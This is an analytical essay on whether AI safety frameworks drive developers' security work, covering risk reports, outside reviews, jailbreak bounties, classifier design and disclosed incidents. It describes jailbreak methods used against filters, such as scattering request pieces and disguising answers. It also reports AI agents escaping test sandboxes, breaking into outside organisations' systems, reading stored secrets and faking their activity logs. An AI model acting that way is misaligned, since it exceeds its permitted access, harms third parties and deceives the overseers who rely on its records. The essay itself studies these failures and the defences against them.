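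The second report, in August, corrected the one from February. For eleven months Anthropic had run contractors' conversations with its models without the biological weapons filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap was still open when Anthropic published the February report, in which it had overlooked these platforms. Staff who reviewed a selection of transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the danger in practice. It still raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low, and warned that the discovery made it more likely that it had missed similar problems.

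Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, said he had been sceptical of these reports but was now glad of them, because Anthropic had revealed alarming things it didn't have to. His view holds only if Anthropic wasn't hiding anything worse. The correction suggests that someone at Anthropic was checking whether its safeguards covered what they should. It also shows how little a reader of the February report could have known, since nobody outside Anthropic could see which conversations went through the filters.

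### What outside reviewers have seen

METR has done most of the published outside reviews. Its first, a pilot in 2025, examined Anthropic's assessment of whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR (2025) received the unredacted assessment, a critical review by an internal team, written answers to its questions, and interviews with important employees. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

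In a March 2026 review, METR examined a similar assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version. Anthropic then sent a revised draft. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the revised draft mostly presented the evidence clearly but that further analysis would have helped in places.

METR was much more critical of the February Risk Report's section on AI that automates research. Anthropic had surveyed its employees about how they used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and people are bad at judging such things about their own work. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had only had the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its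 own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers the revisions it expected Anthropic to make.

METR's willingness to criticise in public makes its agreement more valuable. However, these reviews cover what models might do on their own and how much they might speed up research. They don't audit the ASL-3 defences against theft or the weapons filters, so METR could have agreed with everything it read without anyone noticing the contractors' unfiltered conversations.

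The RSP requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and also omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, has also been able to request a review. Mowshowitz noted that it hadn't done so for the August report. Anthropic also promises a roughly annual outside check of whether it follows the RSP's procedures, but this check won't cover how well the protections work.

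### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic says the evaluators will get deeper access to models and internal information than outside testers usually have. By late November neither company appeared to have said who the evaluators were, what they could see, or whether they had started.

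The nearest deadline is 15 December 2026, when Anthropic is due to publish a policy proposal on how governments could support such evaluators. It will cover who pays them, what access they need and how to protect their independence. Anthropic could meet this deadline before any evaluator has started work, although it says it will draw on its own experience with them.

Embedded evaluators could gather evidence about the forcing-function claim that no published report contains. If they attended planning meetings, they could see whether a manager argued for a security project because it was on the Roadmap, because a customer had asked for it, or because something had just gone wrong. But they would need permission to publish what they learned. They would also have missed Anthropic's preparations for ASL-3, so for that period they would depend on documents and people's memories.

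### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe their safeguards mainly in documents that accompany particular models. Unlike Anthropic, neither appears to publish dated security goals and grade itself against them, so it is harder for the public to tell whether they have fallen behind on planned work.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the closest thing to a common test. It describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside these companies could start operating outside their developers' control. Because one organisation examined all four, the results should be easier to compare than the companies' own reports. But the pilot examined misbehaving agents, so it can't show which company best protects its weights from human thieves.

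The lack of comparable reports also makes it harder to judge whether Anthropic's bandwidth limits resulted from its RSP. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind had installed equally strict limits at about the same time, fear of theft would be a better explanation. Anthropic thought its limits were unusual, but companies have good reason to keep such measures secret, so it may not have known about similar limits elsewhere.

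## Bug bounties and public tests of safeguards

Developers keep most of their defences against theft secret, but they pay outsiders to attack some of their systems and sometimes publish the results. Bug bounties pay people for reporting flaws. Software companies have long run them for ordinary security flaws, such as a bug that lets one customer read another's files, and AI developers now also run them for jailbreaks. Jailbreak bounties are better evidence about safety frameworks than ordinary security bounties, because a company with no framework would probably still want to hear about its security flaws.

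### How the two kinds of bounty work

Anyone can report a security flaw to Anthropic under rules dated 7 May 2026. In August 2025, the company still described its bounties as private. A report must include steps to reproduce the flaw and a working demonstration. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and asks that person to keep it secret until the company gives written permission to discuss it.

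The rules exclude phishing, physical break-ins and anything involving an insider. Few companies would want strangers tricking their staff or breaking into their offices. But a thief could use any of these methods to steal the model weights, so even if participants in this bounty found no vulnerabilities, that would be poor evidence that the weights are safe.

Anthropic runs a separate bug bounty programme for jailbreaks. Under the March 2026 rules in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), researchers apply to join, sign a non-disclosure agreement and get free access to a model protected by the latest filters. Anthropic gives them a set of harmful questions about biology and pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Anthropic alone decides what qualifies. Participants may say that they took part, but they can't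 publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. This restriction keeps working attacks away from people who might use them, but it also lets Anthropic control what the public learns.

| Programme | Date | Top reward | Participants and scope | Published findings | Announcement or rules cite the framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, unreleased filters | August 2024 | $15,000 | Invited; weapons and cyber jailbreaks | Detailed paper | No |
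| Anthropic, public challenge | February 2025 | $55,000 paid in total | Open; eight levels of questions | Summary of results | Yes |
| Anthropic, filters for ASL-3 | May 2025 | $25,000 | Invited; weapons jailbreaks | A few jailbreaks, without details | Yes |
| OpenAI, biology campaigns | From July 2025 | $25,000 | Invited; ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | None apparent | Unclear |
| Google, AI products | October 2025 | $30,000 | Open; security flaws and abuse, not jailbreaks | None apparent | No |
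| Anthropic, ongoing jailbreak bounty | March 2026 rules | $35,000 | Accepted applicants; biology | Some, in research papers | Yes, through ASL-3 |
| OpenAI, safety bounty | March 2026 | Not announced | Open to applicants; mainly misbehaving or hijacked agents, not jailbreaks | None apparent | No |
| Anthropic, security flaws | May 2026 rules | Not in the rules | Open; software and systems | None apparent | No |
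| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | July 2026 | Not announced | Security researchers; Claude Fable 5 | None apparent | No |

Meta and xAI accept reports of security flaws too, but neither appears to have announced a bounty for extracting weapons information from its models. OpenAI (2026) left jailbreaks out of its public safety bounty and said it periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms instead. The public can compare what these companies offer to pay, but few results are available apart from Anthropic's.

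### How Anthropic trains its filters

The ASL-3 filters grew out of research by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of what users may and may not get from the model. In the example for chemical weapons, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help anyone purify restricted chemicals. The researchers turn this list into filters in three steps:

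1. A model with no training to refuse harmful requests writes questions in each category, and then writes harmless and harmful answers.
2. Software makes the examples more varied by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques. A model also invents new attacks.
3. The researchers train one model to judge requests and another to judge answers. They add a large amount of harmless material so that the filters learn not to block innocent users.

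The input classifier reads a request before the main model answers. It also learns to spot attempts to agree on a code that would hide the answer's meaning from anyone who hadn't seen the request. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it, so users can start reading immediately. At each token (a word or part of one), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful and cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a set threshold. A lower threshold would stop more harmful answers but also more harmless ones.

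### What the first testers found

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype. According to Anthropic's announcement of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 of them took part over two months. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, using any technique, for a reward of up to $15,000. Based on usage logs, they spent an estimated 4,700 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

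No participant got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. When answers had to be about as detailed as an unprotected model's, the best result was six out of ten. One participant seemed to have succeeded, but only because of a mistake in how Anthropic had connected the filter to the model. The filter worked, but up to 128 tokens could still reach the user after it flagged an answer.

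The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be a practical product. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons. In automated tests, the protected model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for an unprotected one. The filters refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The prototype had withstood thousands of hours of human attack, but the more practical version had been tested only against automated attacks.

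Participants attacked the filters again in a public challenge in February 2025, and this time four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used one that was nearly universal, and the other two used a series of separate tricks. HackerOne, which runs Anthropic's bounties, reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

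Anthropic ran another bounty in May on filters it was preparing for ASL-3. That bounty and other tests revealed what Anthropic called "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and the company said it had found effective fixes. It planned to strengthen the filters within days or weeks of discovering each new jailbreak by having a model write many variations of the attack and training a filter on them.

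### What later versions changed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses in the older filters. An attacker could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a filter that hadn't seen the question. These attacks often made the model less capable. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 49% under one attack and 32% under another. The gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find another that reduces the model's capability even less.

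The researchers replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to bypass but needed about 50% more computing than the older pair of filters. They then added a filter that needs less computing, which checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones, about a tenth. In the final version, this first check uses calculations the main model has already made while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computing.

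| Version | Serious jailbreaks found | Jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 13 in 695,000 attempts | Four, after 27 hours on average | Two-thirds of the exchange classifier's |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | One, after 100 hours | The baseline |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | None in the bounty | 5.4 times cheaper than the baseline |
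| Final version | The lowest rate of the four | None in 1,700 hours | 40 times cheaper than the baseline |

A serious jailbreak here is one that worked on more than five of the eight questions. The exchange classifier let through about half as many per attempt as the older filters, but that rate is based on only two jailbreaks. If the classifier had been no better than the older filters, testers would have found about four on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The result for the two-stage version makes a real improvement more likely, although Cunningham and colleagues had changed the questions and the payments by then.

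The drop in refusals and computing costs is clearer. The final version flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, whereas the earlier filters had refused an extra 0.38%. If the earlier filters added 23.7% to computing costs, as in the first paper, the final version would add a little under 1%. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier costs had limited how widely Anthropic could use the filters.

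The two-stage version also shows that a bounty's failure to find a jailbreak can be misleading. No participant found one that got fully detailed answers to every question, but experts working outside the bounty did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

### What ties the filters to the policy

The filters are the strongest published example of safeguard engineering that a developer has linked to its framework. In a footnote to their January 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues said they did the work as part of Anthropic's RSP commitments. They wrote this four months before the ASL-3 launch and a year before Karnofsky credited the policy with getting researchers to prioritise the filters, so it can't have been a later attempt to explain a success.

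The filters focus on sustained help with weapons, which also fits the policy, and the bounty later narrowed to weapons too. In August 2024 it covered weapons and cyberattacks, but by May 2025 it covered only weapons. Anthropic then listed the bounty in its ASL-3 report as one way it met the standard's requirements for testing and monitoring. Customer demand is also an unlikely reason for the filters, given their costs, but fear of a disaster or of new laws may have been a reason.

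However, nearly all the evidence for the link comes from Anthropic, and a footnote is easy to write. Anthropic's August 2024 announcement, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, didn't mention the RSP. It said the bounty was in line with commitments the company had made to the White House and under a G7 code of conduct. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) points out that the White House commitments included helping outsiders report flaws. In July 2026, Anthropic still listed its bounties under the G7 code and an industry pledge. These promises might explain why Anthropic had a bounty at all, but they are too general to explain why it concentrated on universal jailbreaks for weapons.

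Anthropic's later work on cyberattacks gives a stronger reason for doubt. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used similar filters to block dangerous hacking requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these as the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied to a model. In the month before the launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers on the problem by moving staff from other teams. Yet in July 2026 the RSP had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic covered them in a separate framework, which it uses to comply with a California law and other regulations.

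By 2026 Anthropic had put a great deal of work into cyber filters that no RSP threshold required. That weakens the idea that it wouldn't have built the weapons filters without the policy. But by then Anthropic knew that the technique worked and had made it much cheaper, and governments were paying close attention to AI and hacking. In 2024 the researchers had to develop the technique before they knew whether it would be practical. If the policy got them to start then, it could have made the cyber filters possible too.

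### What the size of a reward shows

Anthropic's top reward for a jailbreak rose from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025 and $35,000 by March 2026. Jailbreaks may have become harder to find, so that Anthropic had to pay more for people's time. But the company also had far more money by then, and it may have been competing with other bounties for the same testers.

A hundred top rewards would cost Anthropic $3.5 million, less than a thousandth of its 2025 revenue. The engineers and computing behind the filters cost much more, so the size of the reward is poor evidence of how much the company invests in safeguards.

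The chance of winning matters to testers as much as the prize. Suppose that testers as a group need 1,700 hours to find one jailbreak that earns the full $35,000. They would make about $21 an hour on average, which is poor pay for a skilled security researcher. If stronger filters doubled the time needed, the average would drop to about $10, and some testers would probably give up. A bounty can therefore receive fewer reports both because the filters improved and because people stopped trying.

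Raising the reward may not bring many testers back. In *Hacking for Good*, a study of ordinary security bounties on HackerOne, Sridhar and Ng (2021) estimated that a 10% increase in rewards typically brought only 1% to 2% more valid reports. If the same relationship held for larger changes, doubling the reward would bring about 7% to 15% more. They concluded that many hackers also care about things like reputation and experience. They also found that as programmes aged, they received fewer valid reports. Jailbreak testers may respond differently, particularly since Anthropic's secrecy rules make it harder for them to build a reputation from what they find.

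An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of strong safeguards unless outsiders know how many hours people spent testing them. Suppose testers would find a universal jailbreak about once every 1,000 hours if the filters were weak, and once every 5,000 hours if they were strong. After 1,700 hours, the probability of having found nothing is about 18% with weak filters and 71% with strong ones, almost four times as high. After only 100 hours, the probabilities are 90% and 98%, so finding nothing is almost no evidence that the filters are strong. A company that reports only that nobody won its bounty leaves out the most important figure, the number of hours. Cunningham and colleagues reported it, which makes their result useful.

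### Tests by governments and other companies

Government testers don't depend on bounty payments and can spend longer on an attack than most freelancers. One such tester, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested up to December 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also shows that finding one for biological misuse took about ten minutes with one model but more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, with another released six months later.

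AISI's results suggest that a skilled and patient attacker could probably get past any developer's filters. They also suggest that extra work on safeguards can make a large difference, which matters if most would-be attackers are neither skilled nor patient. The results don't show why the safeguards improved.

Within three days of Fable 5's launch, the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past the model's filters. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. The government restricted exports of the model, and Anthropic withdrew it for everyone until July. As far as public accounts show, Anthropic's bounties played no part in the discovery.

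Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. It said that several less capable models, including a competitor's, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. Many security professionals also thought the government had overreacted. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

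Anthropic still trained a new filter, working with the government in response to a specific report while the restrictions were in force. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but that figure covers one known attack and doesn't show how the filter would do against a new one. The filter also interrupts more harmless programming work. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the new safeguards and considered them "extraordinarily strong". This potentially valuable endorsement reached the public only through Anthropic, without the hours spent or the attacks tried.

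The disagreement over how serious the bypass was led Anthropic to propose a severity scale from 0 to 4 for cyber jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to use and is easy to find. If it adds nothing to what existing tools can do, it scores 0. The Amazon bypass would score at or near 0 if Anthropic's account of it is accurate.

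A shared scale would make bounties easier to compare, because a company could report how many jailbreaks it had received at each level without revealing how they worked. But the score depends heavily on which other tools the assessor compares the model with, and a developer assessing its own model has a reason to choose capable ones, which would lower the score. Under the draft, an assessor may raise the calculated score but not lower it, which only partly addresses the problem because the developer could still calculate the score itself.

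## Disclosed breaches and incidents

People who break a filter in a bounty get paid to report it. When something goes wrong outside a test, the people who know about it often have good reasons to keep quiet. The public learns of an incident only if it happens, somebody notices it, and somebody who knows about it makes it public:

reported incidents = incidents × share noticed × share of those disclosed

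A hypothetical company has 20 incidents in a year, notices 5 of them and discloses 2. It then spends heavily on security. The next year it has 10 incidents, notices 5 and again discloses 2. The company has halved its incidents and cut the unnoticed ones from 15 to 5, but its public record looks the same. If it had also become more open and disclosed 4 incidents in the second year, its record would look worse.

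A rise in reported incidents can be a sign of improvement, because good security normally includes good detection. Recent years tend to look better than they were, because some of their incidents haven't been disclosed yet. Comparing companies by their number of disclosed incidents can also mislead, because a company that searches for its own failures and publishes them will have a longer list than one that does neither.

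### The public record

Incidents can be divided into theft from a developer, lapses by the developer, and harm that its models do to others. Safety frameworks focus most on theft of model weights and on people misusing models. They contained much less about models breaking into other companies during tests, which is how most of the 2026 incidents happened.

| Kind | What happened | When | Who made it public |
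|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | A hacker copied details from OpenAI's internal discussions | Early 2023 | The New York Times, July 2024 |
| Lapse | Anthropic ran contractors' conversations without its biological weapons filters | May 2025 to April 2026 | Anthropic, 14 August 2026 |
| Lapse | Contractors used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work | Spring 2026 | Anthropic, 14 August 2026 |
| Harm by models | Claude broke into the systems of three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic, 30 July 2026 |
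| Harm by models | OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website | May 2026 | Reuters, September 2026 |
| Harm by models | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and into OpenAI's own systems | July 2026 | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| Harm by models | Claude took unauthorised actions online during a British government test | By early August 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, 4 August 2026 |
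| Harm by models | A Meta model broke into real systems during tests before release | By late August 2026 | Meta, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack |

Nobody has said that a thief took model weights in any of these cases, though a developer might not announce such a loss.

### The theft OpenAI kept quiet

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from staff discussions. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (The Star, 2024, reprinted from the New York Times) reports that executives told staff about the breach in April 2023 but didn't tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign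 government. The public learned of the breach about 15 months later, because two people who knew about it spoke anonymously to the New York Times.

OpenAI had no safety framework at the time, so the theft can't show whether one works. A framework focused on model weights might not have prevented it, since the hacker took ideas.

The delay in disclosure matters more when outsiders try to work out why a company invested in security. OpenAI adopted its framework in December 2023. An outsider who saw the company strengthening its security around then might have credited the framework, without knowing that the company had suffered a breach earlier that year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee, had also sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. Any of the three could have led to new spending, but the public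 knew only about the framework. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, gave another explanation, telling the New York Times that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT.

Fortune (2024) covered the breach and also reported that one of OpenAI's apps had been storing users' conversations without encryption, a more ordinary flaw that the company fixed.

### Anthropic's unfiltered contractors

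Anthropic failed to apply filters to its contractors' conversations, and those filters were the main safeguard it built for ASL-3. This is the clearest case of a failure in a control that the framework called for. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people exchanged roughly 133 million messages and answers with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors couldn't have screened out someone who wanted to build a weapon. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so Anthropic couldn't carry out its usual reviews of the conversations.

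Karnofsky credits the RSP with getting several departments to cooperate on the filters, but it evidently didn't lead anyone to check that the filters were running everywhere they should. The jailbreak bounties couldn't have found the problem because participants attacked a model with the filters switched on.

However, the RSP probably helped make the failure public. Anthropic disclosed it four months after closing the gap, in a Risk Report that the policy requires. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other developers may have had similar gaps that they didn't look for or didn't disclose. A simple count of disclosed failures would therefore penalize Anthropic for having a policy that requires it to report them.

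The same Risk Report describes a separate failure in which a few contractors gained access for several weeks to models they weren't supposed to use, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. For about two of those weeks, Mythos Preview was available without biological weapons filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outsider's tip. It says nobody took weights or reached customer data. The missing filters were again a matter for ASL-3, but controlling who can use a company's systems is ordinary security for any software company.

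### Models that attacked other organisations

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company didn't know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that the attack had come from its own tests.

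OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned down, when the agents escaped their isolated environment and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release did most of the damage, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

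It is hard to say when OpenAI detected the problem. An internal team saw agents reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, OpenAI opened a security investigation, made repairs and restarted the tests. It worked out what had happened only after another alarm on 19 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July investigation didn't know about the agents' improvised message board, which the internal team had noticed in May. A company can pay for good detection and still miss an incident because the warning doesn't reach the right person.

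OpenAI was using automated monitors to read its models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. It estimates that the current version of its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In its summary, OpenAI doesn't mention any requirement in its framework that the tests violated.

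OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. In the most serious case, the model took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. On 27 July Anthropic told the organisations it could reach, and on 30 July it told the public.

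Anthropic took up to three months to notice these incidents and about a week to disclose them. The first two organisations it contacted hadn't noticed anything either. In a letter to the company, Congressman Greg Casar (2026) argued that nothing Anthropic had told him suggested its own systems would have caught the break-ins. He also complained that it hadn't said how often its models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year. Until it does, the count of three incidents is best treated as a minimum.

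The failure was in the isolation of a test environment run by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. The ASL-3 security standard mainly covers theft of model weights, and in July the RSP had no threshold for cyberattacks. The RSP doesn't appear to have specifically required this isolation, although it depends on tests like these to find out how dangerous a model is.

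KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, published the week of OpenAI's announcement, cautioned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI didn't mean they had avoided such incidents. Within weeks, Meta disclosed one. Reports clustered in July and August partly because companies were searching for incidents at the same time, and some of the incidents were months old. A count by disclosure date would therefore show a much sharper increase than actually occurred.

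### Was routine security neglected?

Anthropic's security work in the spring of 2026, about a year after it activated ASL-3, is the best evidence for Karnofsky's worry that the RSP drew attention away from routine security. Anthropic says it reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to weights or customer data, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity, and retired old configurations.

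These are mostly standard precautions. Anthropic announced bandwidth limits in May 2025, and a year later it was still extending a more ordinary measure, blocking outgoing traffic by default, across its clusters. We would expect that order if Karnofsky is right. But the clusters may include many machines that never held model weights, and Anthropic had grown several times larger over that year, so some of the work may have been on systems that didn't exist in 2025.

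In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, the company's deputy head of security, estimates that its new automated code reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its consumer website. This could mean that earlier reviews weren't thorough enough, or that the tools have improved, since the new reviews rely on AI models that weren't available when many of the bugs appeared. Clinton doesn't say how many incidents there were or whether they were security failures or breakdowns.

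The incidents support the first half of Karnofsky's worry, that Anthropic had routine work to catch up on, better than the second half, that the RSP was to blame. OpenAI had a different framework and made at least as many routine mistakes, such as letting a test continue after an alarm. If two companies with different policies both neglected the basics, rapid growth and competition are more likely causes than one company's emphasis on protecting model weights.

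### The 150 engineers

In its post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It said the effort began in early April, which was more than three months before it discovered that Claude had broken into any systems. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the move as part of the company's reaction to the July disclosures, but the April start weakens the case for treating it as evidence that incidents drive spending.

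As part of the effort, some Anthropic researchers also moved to security and safeguards, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic gives three reasons for the effort: Mythos had become capable enough to attract well-funded attackers, staff were using AI agents on a scale that existing monitoring couldn't handle, and new infrastructure was appearing faster than the security team could protect it.

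The RSP is not among those reasons. However, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* had warned that many of its goals would take large company-wide efforts, and one of those goals is to make many smaller security improvements. The April effort looks a lot like that, but an outsider would expect roughly the same thing if managers were simply afraid of attackers, so it does little to show whether the Roadmap was working. The tip about the contractors also arrived in April and might have added to the urgency, but nobody has published the exact date.

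Anthropic says this work overlooked one area, the testing of models, which is where the July incidents turned up.

### Controls that followed the incidents

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training and added safeguards after the incidents. Anthropic built a classifier that watches models during tests, blocks escape attempts and alerts a human. It also moved its riskiest hacking tests to better-isolated systems and asked outside testers to check that the environment is sealed before every test. OpenAI adopted stronger isolation, moved staff to security and safety, and now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests.

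One of OpenAI's new rules seems to respond to a mistake on 27 June, when staff received an alarm and let the test run. Under the new rule, when one of the most serious alarms goes off, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The incident is by far the most likely reason for the rule because the two match so closely, though a company might have written such a rule without an incident.

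The same pattern appears on a smaller scale when customers misuse a model. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and the company says it strengthened its safeguards after each one. Anthropic found no malicious activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger protection against misuse for hacking. That is encouraging, but the report would not include misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

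Incidents are the clearest alternative to the forcing-function claim as an explanation for spending in the second half of 2026. The new controls came soon afterwards and addressed what had gone wrong, and two companies with different frameworks adopted similar controls. A framework can still shape how a company responds. OpenAI says it tightened security because of the incident and, separately, because of the abilities of its next model, Astra. Models in that class may reach the "critical" level for hacking, a category from OpenAI's framework, so OpenAI monitors them during all internal work with tools, not only during training and tests. The incident explains why OpenAI acted that summer, and the framework may explain why it treated some models more strictly than others. But a company without a framework would probably also monitor its most capable hacking model most closely.

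Earlier investment may also have affected the response. Anthropic already knew how to train classifiers that interrupt a model while it is working, partly because it had built them for ASL-3, and it used another classifier to stop escapes. If the RSP led to the ASL-3 classifiers, it may have made the escape classifier quicker to build, even though Anthropic didn't build that one because of the RSP.

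OpenAI's 2023 breach could possibly explain Anthropic's original ASL-3 work, but none of the 2026 incidents can. The breach became public in July 2024, three months before Anthropic published its list of planned security measures, and it gave every AI company a reason to worry about intruders. However, Anthropic had already promised ASL-3 security in 2023 and had many of the measures in place by the time it published the list.

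### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which defines four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
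- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens during a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

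This law therefore wouldn't require a developer to report that a spy had copied a model's weights, as long as nobody was hurt. Yet the best-known security measures in Anthropic's framework are meant to prevent weight theft.

A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" either, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody was hurt, so the law's deception clause comes closest to covering the attack. The law excludes tests designed to bring out deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, though KQED reports that the exclusion applies to tests like it. METR later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, and a lawyer might argue that this counts as deceiving the developer. Those findings came out 16 days after the hearing. The emergency office has since told Mission Local that the law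 isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | One of the four kinds of incident above | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | An annual report, starting in 2028 |
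| The EU's AI Act | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | Without undue delay | No duty to publish |

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies the 72-hour reporting deadline as a marked departure from California's law, but the two laws cover similar incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that they define catastrophic risk identically, and the list of reportable incidents in *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki matches California's almost item for item. New York would therefore probably not have required a report on the Hugging Face incident, since the shorter deadline applies only to incidents that meet the definition.

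In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and they can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* identifies a gap in this duty, which begins once a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage. The law may still have covered GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack if OpenAI was selling that model in Europe.

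California's law also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids them from misleading the public about whether they do. From 2026, a company may therefore be following its own policy partly because the law requires it, which makes it harder to attribute recent spending to the policy alone.

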